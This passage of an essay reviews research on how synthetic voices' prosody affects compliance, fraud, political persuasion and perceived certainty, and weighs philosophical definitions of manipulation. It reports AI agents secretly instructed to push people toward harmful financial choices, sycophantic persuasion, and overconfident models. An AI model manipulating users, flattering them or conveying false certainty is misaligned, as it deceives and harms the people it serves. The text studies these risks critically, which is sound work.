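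The result is also fragile. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from barely above 1 to about 2.2, so the true acceptance rate for the medium request could be anywhere from 40% to 59%. After starting the analysis, the researchers excluded people who spent less than 18 seconds on the page with the recording. The rule is sensible but wasn't in the plan, and with a p-value of 0.047, excluding a handful of people could change whether the result is significant.

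A later model that also included technological savviness and a rational style of decision-making had a similar result (p = 0.036). It doesn't independently confirm the effect, because it used the same participants and the researchers selected its predictors by dropping nonsignificant ones.

Leschanowsky and colleagues recommend caution too. They suggest that hearing both words at the same pace prompts people to reflect, while an imbalance makes them fall back on habit, which for many people means accepting. This explanation could be true, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

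The null results are not strong evidence against an effect either. Only about 64 people heard each version of the medium request, and a study would need almost 400 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. The experiment therefore rules out only a large version of the predicted pattern.

The content of the request had a much clearer effect. With the normal sentence, acceptance fell from 87.3% for the mild request to 25% for the intrusive one. In the merged analysis, each step up in intrusiveness divided the odds of acceptance by almost five.

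**Did listeners notice?** Before the main experiment, 26 people compared altered recordings of the sentence with the original. All could pick out a word slowed to 60% of its normal rate, but a 20% increase in speed was harder to spot, especially in "Decline". People in the main experiment had no original to compare with and heard the altered word at the end of a long message.

Afterwards they rated how much the speed of the two words had contributed to their decision, with an average of 3.16 out of 7. People who had heard the normal sentence gave similar ratings (p = 0.24), so a moderate rating doesn't mean that someone had noticed anything. Those who heard an altered version were no less satisfied with their choice. These results can't show undetected influence unless the alteration affected people's choices.

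### Fraudulent phone calls

Fraud is the clearest case of a request against the listener's interests. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 American adults about scam calls and interviewed 12 people in depth. Each survey respondent judged one recording or transcript and said whether they would comply. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, whose Llama Full Duplex was one of the voice models tested.

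Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and the figure reached 36% for calls that appeared to come from a relative in distress. Leading voice models were often rated about as highly as human callers, and occasionally slightly higher.

These percentages include people who were unsure. They also come from a survey in which people judged a clip and predicted what they would do, with no caller waiting for an answer. Someone who gets a real call might be more suspicious, or too worried to be suspicious.

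The strongest predictor of compliance that the researchers measured was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they thought the caller was human. This may seem to show that people comply because of the script and that the voice hardly matters.

Some of the results support that conclusion. Three of the scenarios used the same five AI voices, and the odds of compliance were about three times as high for a donation request as for a message about a bank card. The script seems to explain the difference. But the prosody may have differed too, because current voice models adapt their delivery to the text. A good one will read a plea for help more warmly than a notice about an account.

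The 36% figure can't settle the matter, because the distressing story came with a cloned voice. The script and the voice changed together.

The rating of persuasiveness is even harder to interpret. People gave it after hearing the whole call, so it covers the story, wording, tone and timing. It was also correlated with ratings of how trustworthy and human the caller seemed. And it is nearly the same measure as willingness to comply, since people inclined to do what a caller wants will naturally describe the caller as persuasive. The finding does suggest that sounding human is less important than sounding convincing, but a caller can sound convincing because of the words or the delivery.

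Comparing a recording with its transcript is a better test, because the words stay the same. In the interviews, several people told Heiding and colleagues that the AI voices had made them suspicious, while the same conversation seemed less artificial as text. The researchers cite this as evidence that voice is a particularly powerful medium for fraud, but it suggests the opposite, and is more consistent with the permission experiment, where people accepted spoken requests less readily than written ones. With only 12 interviews, though, it is at most weak evidence.

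*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) comes close to separating the effect of the voice from that of the script. It had human speakers and AI voices deliver identical scam scripts, and it varied features such as pauses in the AI versions. However, it asked listeners whether each voice was human and how sure they were, not whether they would comply.

Whether people think a caller is an AI is a poor guide to whether they would comply. In the phishing survey, people correctly labelled about 70% of AI voices but also mistook more than half of the human callers for AI, so many were suspicious of everyone. Some of them still said they might comply.

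Listeners' beliefs about a caller can still affect how they respond. In the Mandarin experiment that labelled the same clips as human or AI, the "human" label raised donations and advice-following as well as trust. A study that compares a human voice with an obviously artificial one may therefore be measuring the effect of listeners' beliefs about the speaker as much as the effect of prosody.

### One prompt, two voices

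Experiments on political persuasion separate the voice from the script more successfully, though most of them measure opinions.

Preece points out in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* that men and women tend to argue differently as well as sound different, so comparing human speakers can't show which difference affects listeners. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents talked to 4,300 people by phone and tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

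Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, reports that the voice made no meaningful difference to persuasion overall. But female voices were less persuasive when the message conflicted with stereotypes about women, while male voices had no such disadvantage. An overall average can therefore hide an effect that depends on the combination of voice and message.

The same prompt doesn't produce the same words in a live conversation, because the agent responds to what people say, and they may talk differently to a male voice than to a female one. Male- and female-sounding voices also differ in timbre, not just prosody. Still, with 4,300 people, the experiment was far better able to detect a small effect than the laboratory studies of flights and meals.

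Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used the same speech software throughout and varied what the AI argued. In the UK, 616 people rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the experiment. Most talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes in between, while a control group recorded their own views.

When the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When they told it to maintain the opposite, opinions moved 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, the model still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

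The arguments probably explain much of the difference between the two assigned positions. The model brought in new facts or examples in 98% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and 88% when it argued "too far". It also changed the subject much more often when it argued "too far". Because there was only one topic, it's hard to tell whether the model was biased or just had better material on one side.

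People didn't seem to notice any of this. They found the model about equally persuasive whichever position it took. Frantzi and colleagues used another AI model to check the transcripts for sycophancy, meaning flattery or a reluctance to challenge the user. People found the model more persuasive when it was sycophantic, but the study detected no link between sycophancy and how far their opinions moved.

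This casts further doubt on the phishing survey's measure of persuasiveness. If people can rate an AI as more persuasive without changing their minds any further, a high rating may partly show that they enjoyed the conversation.

The evidence for that gap also has limits. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. The confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as that of arguing "too far". The checks also used transcripts, so they covered flattering words but not a flattering tone.

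### Spoken AI against human speakers

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the effects of AI and human speech on the political opinions of more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race. Participants listened to a recorded clip of a person or GPT-4o, or talked with one of them, and then stated a hypothetical party preference. AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and AI conversations 65% as much as human ones. A week later, the effects of the AI versions were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

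These figures are out of date, because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and models have become far better at both arguing and speaking. It is also unclear from the test why the people did better than the model, because the two differed in wording, voice and conversational skill.

AI can be more persuasive than people without using a voice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a frontier model was more persuasive in writing than expert humans who had prepared and had incentives to do well. However, neither side could use pitch, pauses or warmth of tone, and a skilled canvasser may lose more than a machine does when the conversation moves to text.

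*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares AI persuaders, in both speech and text, with control conversations but not with human persuaders. The 24 people who talked to the AI aloud changed their views more than people in the control conversations did (p = 0.002), and so did people who conversed with it by text. Because those who talked aloud could also read a transcript as they went, the study shows that AI can still persuade people in spoken conversation, but not that speech adds to the effect.

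### From opinions to actions

Opinions may be a poor guide to compliance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations changed both what people thought and what they did, but the two effects were uncorrelated. Giving information on the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (r = 0.85) but not with changes in behaviour (r = −0.16).

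If facts do so little to make people act, the political experiments may overstate how much the script matters for compliance. Compliance could instead come from other parts of the script, such as how directly the speaker asks, and partly from the voice.

The voice could also affect people before anyone makes a request. The Kansas survey described by KU News linked enjoyment of an assistant with less perceived security risk, and someone who sees little risk has less reason to refuse a permission request.

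Charity appeals provide the best evidence that delivery itself can change what people do. In three studies, researchers gave a conversational AI a trembling voice. Listeners saw it as more vulnerable, felt more concern for it and became more willing to donate. In a large field experiment, online charity advertisements with a trembling voice also got more clicks. That experiment avoids the main weakness of the permission and phishing studies because people were responding to real advertisements.

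A click doesn't show that the listener went on to donate, though, and giving to a real charity isn't usually against the listener's interests. A trembling voice also suits a plea for help, but it might well put people off if it asked for credit card details, because the request could sound fraudulent. Similarly, in Torre's investment games, a cheerful voice apparently helped most when the speaker also made a promise. A designer who wants compliance probably has to choose the voice and the script together.

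## Manipulation: when influence through the voice bypasses judgement

The charity advertisements with a trembling voice got more clicks, but that doesn't mean the charity manipulated anyone. People who give because a stranger sounds distressed often have a good reason to. Whether the charity is manipulating listeners is less clear when nobody is distressed and a setting in a speech engine produces the tremble. The answer depends partly on facts about listeners and partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers still dispute.

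The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no reasonable choice. But plenty of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion is harmless. Dressing smartly for a job interview gives the employer little real evidence about what the applicant is like every day, but few people would call it manipulation. A useful definition has to distinguish this kind of influence from manipulative tactics such as guilt trips.

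### Rival definitions and a voice tuned to sell

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". They consider the harm to people's autonomy more serious than the money manipulation can cost them. People can't weigh up an influence they don't know about, so their decision is less their own than it seems.

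A voice tuned to sell is hard to classify under this definition, because customers can hear the voice but can't tell that the company chose its delivery because it sold more, or how much it influenced them. Whether it counts as manipulation therefore depends on how much customers need to know. If they had to understand the psychology, nearly all speech would be manipulation, since few people can explain why a warm voice appeals to them. A more workable test is whether people's ordinary assumptions about the influence are correct. Listeners assume that the cheerful voice in an advertisement is meant to sell them something, but they probably don't assume this of an assistant that reads out a list of flights.

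Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that hidden influence and manipulation can each occur without the other. A nurse who assists in an operation affects a patient who notices nothing, but this isn't manipulation. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father manipulates his daughter openly by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. A voice assistant that sounded wounded whenever a customer tried to cancel would be a similar case. Klenk also points out that hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues define it, has to succeed. By that definition, if a caller sees through the tactic, the company has only tried to manipulate them, so the same recording could manipulate some callers and not others.

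Manipulation is often said to bypass reason, but this description fits either too few uses of a voice or too many, depending on how it is read. Read literally, it requires that the listener not deliberate at all, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it. Almost nothing a voice can do meets that standard. Someone who hears two meals described and picks one has deliberated, however appealing one of the voices was. If "bypassing reason" instead means influencing someone by anything other than a reason, it covers every pleasant voice and every smart suit.

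Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation makes people's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. This view fits the evidence on prosody better. In Guyer and colleagues' experiment, a confident voice swayed even people who thought hard about the message, by making their thoughts about it more favourable. On this account, a voice tuned to sell is manipulative if it leaves customers less able to tell a good offer from a bad one.

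In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as something close to trickery. On his account, there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This account suits prosody particularly well because a voice can misdirect attention or feeling even when every word is true. For example, an assistant can draw attention away from a price by mumbling it, though correctly, and announcing a free gift with delight.

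Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standards count. Noggle used the manipulator's own, so a designer who makes customers excited about a product manipulates them only if she thinks the excitement is unwarranted. Others ask whether the excitement is in fact unwarranted, in which case a sincere designer with a bad product would also be manipulating customers. If software picks the voice by trial and error, there may be no designer who has an opinion about whether the excitement is warranted.

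Manipulation can also be a kind of pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. A machine could apply the same pressure by sounding impatient or disappointed. But a delightful voice applies no pressure, so if manipulation were only pressure, even the most seductive sales voices wouldn't count as manipulative. Most philosophers who write about pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation.

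Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On his account, manipulators use a method because it works, without caring whether it shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. He originally called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested someone lazy, when manipulators can be clever and thorough. He now calls it indifference, which describes some commercial testing rather well, since a company can run thousands of careful comparisons to find the voice that sells most without ever asking why it sells.

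Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will fit every case. He thinks influence can be more or less manipulative, depending on features such as whether it exploits a weakness and how far it departs from what people expect. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, finding the particular feature that makes an influence suspect often matters more than agreeing on a definition.

### What experts and users object to

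Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, made the first attempt to do this for voice assistants. The experts were the six researchers themselves. They collected examples and identified six properties of voice interfaces that a company could exploit:

- Speech may be only one way to use a service, so a company can make people go elsewhere for the options it doesn't want them to choose.
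- Users can't see which commands exist.
- The sound fills a room, and nobody can look away from it.
- It can be hard to tell whose app is speaking.
- Speech runs in one direction, so people can't skim it or easily go back.
- The voice can change in tone, volume or identity.

They found some of their examples in real products. For instance, a new user could join Amazon Prime by talking to an Echo speaker but had to visit a website to cancel.

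Only the last property on the list involves prosody. Owens and colleagues compare it to a cookie banner that shows "accept" in a bold colour and "decline" in pale grey. An assistant could read out the option that collects the most data loudly and clearly, then rush through the alternative, the way television advertisements rush through the conditions at the end.

The researchers then surveyed 93 American smart speaker users. Each person got three of 12 short scenarios, read the user's lines aloud and played recordings of the assistant's replies. The researchers had designed six of the scenarios to be deceptive. People called these problematic in 41% of responses and unproblematic in 44%. They called the other six problematic in only 8% of responses.

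One pair of scenarios tested prosody directly. The user asks to cancel a premium membership, and the assistant lists the benefits, then explains what to say to keep them and, last, what to say to cancel. In one version, the voice gets much quieter for the cancellation instructions. Based on the published percentages, 9 out of 24 people found this version problematic, compared with 6 out of 24 for the version with steady volume. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The six who objected to the steady version were probably annoyed by the script itself.

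Their comments are more informative. One person noticed that the "ad" part was louder but wasn't sure whether this was deliberate. Another called the answer manipulative and mentioned the quiet instructions. A third found the assistant pushy but considered that normal when cancelling a subscription, and a fourth saw no problem because they could understand every word. A rating of "unproblematic" can therefore come from someone who missed the tactic or is used to it. The survey also measured only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the quiet version would keep more people subscribed.

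People were less likely to object to a scenario if they found it realistic. This is a problem for the hidden influence definition. If influence is hidden only when people don't expect it, companies could make tuned voices less manipulative just by using them everywhere. The trickery account avoids this problem because an unwarranted emotion is still unwarranted when everyone expects it.

### The argument against persuasive prosody

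Feldman (2024), in *The Voice*, compares synthetic speech with a technique in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, whose users control other people through subtle changes in pitch, rhythm and intonation. He warns that AI could bring this kind of individual influence to an industrial scale. His paper is a provocation, not an experiment, and the ratings studies give little support to his view that a credible voice is lower, slower and more confident.

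A more careful version of the argument has four premises:

1. The delivery of a message changes what people decide, apart from its content.
2. Listeners can't notice this influence or allow for it.
3. The influence serves the provider against the listener.
4. Influence of that kind is manipulation.

The evidence that delivery changes decisions is mixed. The strongest comes from the charity advertisements. The investment game and the flight bookings showed no reliable effect, and the positive results from the meal experiment and the Mandarin study by Zhang and colleagues are shaky. None of these results resembles the control that Herbert imagined. But most of the experiments were too small to detect modest effects, which can be worth a lot to a company with millions of customers.

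The premise about noticing combines two abilities, detecting a persuasive voice and correcting for it, and people seem to be better at the first. Most participants in the Mandarin study could name the styles afterwards, and a few people who booked flights suspected the assistant of manipulation.

People can also miss a hidden aim completely. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which did not study voices, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some agents had secret instructions to push a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with these agents. For a neutral agent, the paper gives the figure as 28% in one place and 36% in another.

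Yet 87% of people who discussed money with the simpler manipulative agent found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the agent was also given psychological tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious. The agent with tactics led no more people to a harmful choice, so an agent given the wrong goal can probably do as much harm without being taught any tactics.

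Correcting for an influence is harder than noticing it, because listeners don't know its size. A customer who realises that a voice is warm can't tell whether the warmth has changed her decision. If she corrects too much, she may turn down a good offer. None of the experiments on prosody warned listeners that a designer had tuned the voice and then measured whether the warning helped, so this part of the premise is plausible but largely untested.

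Whether the influence works against the listener depends on the product. Getting people to believe false health information clearly does, but most experiments record what people chose, not whether they were worse off for it. Outsiders can also be too quick to assume that they were. The writer Sarah Skwire criticises a book on manipulative marketing for this, suggesting that its authors call a practice manipulative because customers make choices that the authors consider irrational. Returned goods, cancelled subscriptions and later regret would be better evidence of harm, and companies already hold much of it.

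The last premise depends on how manipulation is defined, and some definitions require less than the other premises establish. If manipulation is hidden influence, it doesn't matter whom the influence serves, because people can manipulate someone for that person's own good. If it is trickery or pressure, it doesn't matter whether the listener notices. A voice that meets all the other premises would count as manipulative under most definitions. Many persuasive voices won't meet them all, so the argument can show that particular voices are manipulative, but not that persuasive prosody is manipulative in general.

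### In defence of a persuasive voice

Designers can reply that no voice is neutral. Even a monotone has a pitch and a pace, and listeners will read something into it. In a survey by Owens and colleagues, some people heard an assistant as "sassy" and one thought it sounded almost jealous, although the researchers hadn't tried to give it any such tone. The wording probably contributed. If every voice influences people somehow, it seems odd to object when a designer influences them on purpose.

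The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and Jones takes advantage of this to knock a rival for a job off the train as the doors close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. In the same way, a company has to choose some voice, but instead of the one that sells most, it could choose the one that leaves the most people able to repeat the price and the cancellation terms.

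It could also choose a voice that people enjoy. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners were more likely to want to talk to agents with faster speech, fewer pauses between clauses and more varied pitch. These are correlations, but the paper suggests all three as candidates for tuning. If a voice tuned this way also happens to sell more, the extra sales are closer to an accidental bump than to what Jones did.

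A second defence is that people do all this to each other. Doctors soften their voices for bad news, and good salespeople sound delighted to see everyone. Cohen argues that manipulation in this broad sense eases awkwardness and insecurity and isn't typically bad. Feldman points out that we sometimes want to be manipulated, and that nobody would welcome a warning about it in the middle of a rousing speech in *Henry V*. On this view, there is no reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard than a shop assistant.

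This is a strong defence of warmth and expressiveness in themselves, but a weaker defence of what companies can do with them, because companies can test voices on far more people. A shop assistant has one voice and a few dozen customers a day, so he can't learn much about which tone of voice sells. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 41%, a study needs about 38,000 people in each group, roughly a hundred times as many as for a rise to 50%. None of the prosody experiments described here is nearly that large, but a company that handles a million calls a month could test that many people in three days. If it then used the better voice for ten million requests, about 100,000 more people would accept.

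The company can then fit the voice to each customer. A salesperson does this too, but he has no record of every previous conversation, and people can learn that he charms everyone by watching him with someone else. Customers who hear only the voice fitted to them can't make that comparison.

Large-scale testing also makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know how a voice affects sales. A salesperson may have no idea how much his charm helps, but a company with test results knows the effect of a voice to the nearest percentage point. Even so, nobody at the company may have intended any particular effect, because software can generate variations of a voice and keep the most successful ones. Philosophers disagree about whether software can manipulate people without a human intention behind it. One answer is that the designers are responsible if they didn't take enough care to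 prevent it. This seems right for voices, because a company that tells software to maximise sales should expect that it might find a voice that exploits people's weaknesses.

A third defence, and probably the best reason for improving synthetic voices, is that clear, pleasant speech helps people understand. Pias and colleagues note that hands-free assistants could particularly benefit older people and people with disabilities or visual impairments, and a harsh or garbled voice would waste that benefit. Better understanding also engages people's judgement, so a clearer voice that sells more because customers understand the offer isn't manipulative under any of these definitions.

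A company could check whether a voice bypasses customers' judgement by testing it on a bad offer as well as a good one. If the voice helps people understand, sales of the good offer should rise and sales of the bad one should fall. If both rise, the voice is doing something other than helping people judge. The test isn't perfect, because a clear voice might raise both by keeping customers on the line long enough to hear each offer in full. But the company could run it with the software it already uses to compare sales, and would learn much more than by asking people whether they liked the voice.

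Finally, influence that works without giving reasons can still serve a person's own goals. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without forcing them, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Someone who downloads an exercise app may want an encouraging voice because knowing the reasons to exercise has never been enough to get them to do it.

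If people ask for an encouraging voice and can turn it off, there is little to object to. The case is harder when a company decides what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The friend's action may well be justified, but it would still have been better to find another way to help. By the same reasoning, a health service that gets equally good results from a plain voice and a clear explanation should prefer them to a voice that works without the patient knowing why.

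### The same four voices under each definition

The definitions often agree about extreme cases but disagree about ordinary ones. The table applies them to four uses of prosody possible with current software.

| Manipulation as | Slower voice for older listeners | Warm voice on a medication reminder | Urgent voice at checkout | Favoured option read more brightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Probably not, since its purpose is obvious | Usually not, since people can hear it | Yes, unless listeners spot the contrast |
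| Worse reasoning | No, it gives people time to think | No, if the patient wants to take the medicine | Yes, if people stop thinking too soon | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Only if the warmth misleads the patient | Yes, unless there is a real deadline | Yes, unless the option deserves the attention |
| Pressure | No | Only if the voice nags or sounds disappointed | Yes | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if the company chose the pace for sales alone | Only if nobody cares why patients comply | Yes, if the company chose it for sales alone | Yes, if the company chose it for sales alone |

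The slower voice is the easiest to defend. People in the flight-booking study indicated that it gave them more time to decide, which is nearly the opposite of bypassing their judgement. Slowing the voice for all older people could still be a mistake, because many hear perfectly well and may find the pace patronising. A speed control would be better than a setting based on age. If a company keeps the slower voice because it finds that older customers then agree to more extras, it becomes manipulative on Klenk's account, even though the recording hasn't changed.

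With the medication reminder, the difficulty comes when the patient has a good reason to refuse. Someone who wants to stop taking a drug because of its side effects needs to call a doctor, and a voice that sounds let down could discourage this. The reminder would then be like the doctor in the 1986 example, whose patient takes a drug to avoid upsetting them. A designer could keep the warm voice for the reminder and use the same warmth when the patient says no. (A voice that implies someone is personally worried about the patient raises a separate problem of deception.)

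The urgent voice at checkout doesn't fit the hidden influence definition well. Many of the Mandarin participants recognised the false urgency and disliked it, yet plenty of people would still call it a classic sales trick. It also didn't work very well in that study, and if manipulation has to succeed, a company could escape the charge because its attempt failed. The trickery account gives a more sensible answer, because it depends on whether there is a reason to hurry. A voice can properly sound urgent in a fire, or when the last train of the night is about to sell out, but not when the same offer will be available tomorrow.

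Reading one option more brightly is the hardest of the four to defend. A traveller comparing two flights expects the assistant to read both the same way, just as they would expect a printed list to use one typeface. If the assistant sounds more pleased about the flight that pays the company more commission, it is recommending that flight without saying so. Only the pressure account wouldn't count this as manipulation, and few philosophers think manipulation is only a matter of pressure. The evidence that a brighter reading works is weak, since it comes mainly from the meal experiment and the Mandarin shopping tasks, but the company's testing could show whether it works on its own customers.

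The company could defend the brighter reading if the favoured flight were the best for this traveller and the assistant explained why, for instance that it was cheaper and refundable. The traveller could then check the reason and ignore the tone. This is also the easiest of the four cases to investigate, because both readings are in the same conversation. Anyone with a recording could compare their pitch, pace and loudness, then repeat the request to see whether the assistant uses the brighter voice for whichever flight earns more commission.

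## When a voice deceives: false signals of certainty, feeling and humanity

An assistant that reads out one flight in a brighter voice than the others can steer a traveller towards it without causing any false belief about the flights. This may be manipulation, but it is deception only if the traveller comes to believe something false, such as that the assistant's owner has no stake in the choice.

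Either can occur without the other. Suppose a caller tries to cancel a subscription, and the assistant repeats its offer in a more and more insistent tone until she gives in. She knows that it is a machine and what the company wants, so nothing has deceived her, but the pressure is manipulative. Now suppose the synthetic narrator of a museum's audio guide pauses for breath, and visitors assume that an actor recorded it. They are wrong, but the mistake doesn't steer any decision of theirs. (Noggle's trickery account would still count this as manipulation if the museum planted the belief on purpose.)

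A voice can mislead even when every word is true. Feldman cites a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that someone had slowed down so that she sounded drunk, though the words were all hers. Listeners infer from delivery how sure a speaker is, what she feels and what state she is in. These inferences have some basis when the speaker is a person, because doubt, grief and alcohol change how people talk, but software can produce the same sounds without any of those causes.

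### What certainty sounds like

Louise Goupil and colleagues studied the prosody of certainty in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (2021), using the same reverse correlation method as the "bonjour" experiment. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of made-up words, which varied in loudness and pace as well as pitch. In one session they picked the speaker who sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one who sounded more dishonest.

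Nearly the same prosody made speakers seem certain and honest. They seemed so when their pitch fell, they started the word loudly and they spoke fast, although the effect of pace on honesty just missed statistical significance. Average pitch and loudness made no reliable difference. Listeners' answers to the two questions matched for 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That match is closer than it looks, because listeners who were asked the same question about the same pair twice repeated their answer only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

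Goupil and colleagues then applied these patterns to recordings and played them to new listeners. They told 20 people that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and 17 heard the expected patterns as more certain. They told another 20 that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of these heard the assured voices as more honest, but seven heard them as less honest. An assured tone can therefore make a speaker seem less honest if listeners have a reason to expect a bluff.

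Most people couldn't say which cues they were using. Their most common belief was that speakers who are certain have lower voices, but this cue had made no reliable difference in the first experiment. English and Spanish speakers who knew no French rated the certainty of the voices the same way the French listeners did, so the pattern isn't limited to French listeners.

The researchers think a doubtful tone comes from mental effort. Speech normally gets lower and quieter as the breath runs out, and the effort of speaking while unsure slows people down and disrupts this pattern. If that is right, the tone is a by-product of doubt. A speech engine doesn't produce it in the same way, and can give a wrong answer the same falling pitch as a right one. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites evidence that the cues that make people sound confident have the same effects on listeners in synthetic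 speech.

A voice that never hesitates may also get less scrutiny. Goupil's listeners remembered words slightly better when the prosody sounded unreliable, apparently because that caught their attention.

### Does an assured tone mean a right answer?

Research on how AI systems convey confidence has mostly dealt with text. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies on the subject, which varied the wording, the numbers or the evidence shown, but not the tone of voice.

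Results for text suggest that designers can't simply match a voice's tone to how sure a language model says it is. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on a narrow task about authors' ages and recorded their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reported higher confidence when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 reported higher confidence when it was right, but the correlation was only 0.12, so its confidence accounted for less than 2% of the variation in correctness. Overall, the scores were a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

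*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than as the user's. They had almost no confidence in some wrong answers from a user, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own. A voice that accurately expressed this confidence would still mislead people. A company would do better to measure how often its system is right about each kind of question.

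Cautious wording may not be enough to correct a false impression of certainty. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of written medical advice from chatbots, people rated answers as confident even when the wording was tentative, such as "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." An assured voice could weaken that "probably" further, although the study didn't test speech. But people were sometimes less willing to follow the advice than its confidence ratings would suggest, for example when it concerned a feverish child.

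The best evidence on tone comes from Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. Students identified 96 ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a talking system called SAM, which was right exactly half the time. For each ship, they could accept SAM's advice or enter their own answer. One group heard SAM speak in a monotone, and another heard its pitch rise and fall at random. For the third group, SAM's pitch fell when its advice was right and rose when it was wrong.

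The researchers used a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to score how well people told correct advice from incorrect advice. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct advice a person accepted, F is the share of incorrect advice they accepted, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve.

| SAM's voice | d′ | What this could mean: right advice accepted / wrong advice accepted |
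|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 2.06 | 85% / 15% |
| Random rises and falls | 2.16 | 86% / 14% |
| Rises and falls that matched accuracy | 4.54 | 99% / 1% |

(The last column assumes that people made both kinds of mistake equally often.) The students rated both lively voices as more human than the monotone, but only the informative one helped them. It also raised their trust in SAM compared with the monotone.

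This was a best case, because SAM's tone always matched its accuracy, which no real system could manage. Carter and colleagues had also told the third group what the inflections meant and made the group practise distinguishing them. Still, the experiment shows that prosody can help people rely on a system when its answers are right, and that a human-sounding but uninformative melody does practically nothing to improve their judgement.

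### Two answers in the same tone

Suppose a pharmacy's phone assistant is right 95% of the time about opening hours, but only 60% of the time about whether a medicine is in stock, because the stock list is often out of date. It says "We're open until eight" and "We have that in stock" in the same assured tone. A caller who gets a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes on a trip, while checking with staff takes 5 minutes. Checking therefore saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 5/20, or 25%.

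Callers who knew the two error rates would accept the answers about opening hours and check the ones about stock. They would make five wasted trips and 100 checks, which would take 600 minutes in total. But callers who hear the same tone for both kinds of answer may learn only that the assistant is right 77.5% of the time overall. An error rate of 22.5% is just under the threshold for checking, so they would check nothing and make 45 wasted trips, which would take 900 minutes.

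The uniform tone can also make people too cautious. If a wasted trip took 30 minutes, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of about 17%. Callers would then check every answer, including 95 correct ones about opening hours, and lose 1,000 minutes. If they knew the two error rates, they could lose only 650.

The tone misleads even the 60 callers whose medicine is on the shelf, because the true sentence they heard sounded more reliable than it was. If the pharmacy knows the error rates and keeps the tone anyway, it can hardly claim that it misleads callers by mistake.

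The pharmacy could have the assistant say, in a less certain voice, that the stock list may be out of date. *MetaFaith* (2025) takes a similar approach in text, with a prompt that lets a model use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only when they match its actual confidence. Admitting doubt needn't put customers off. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted a system more when it expressed moderate uncertainty.

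### Sympathy from a machine

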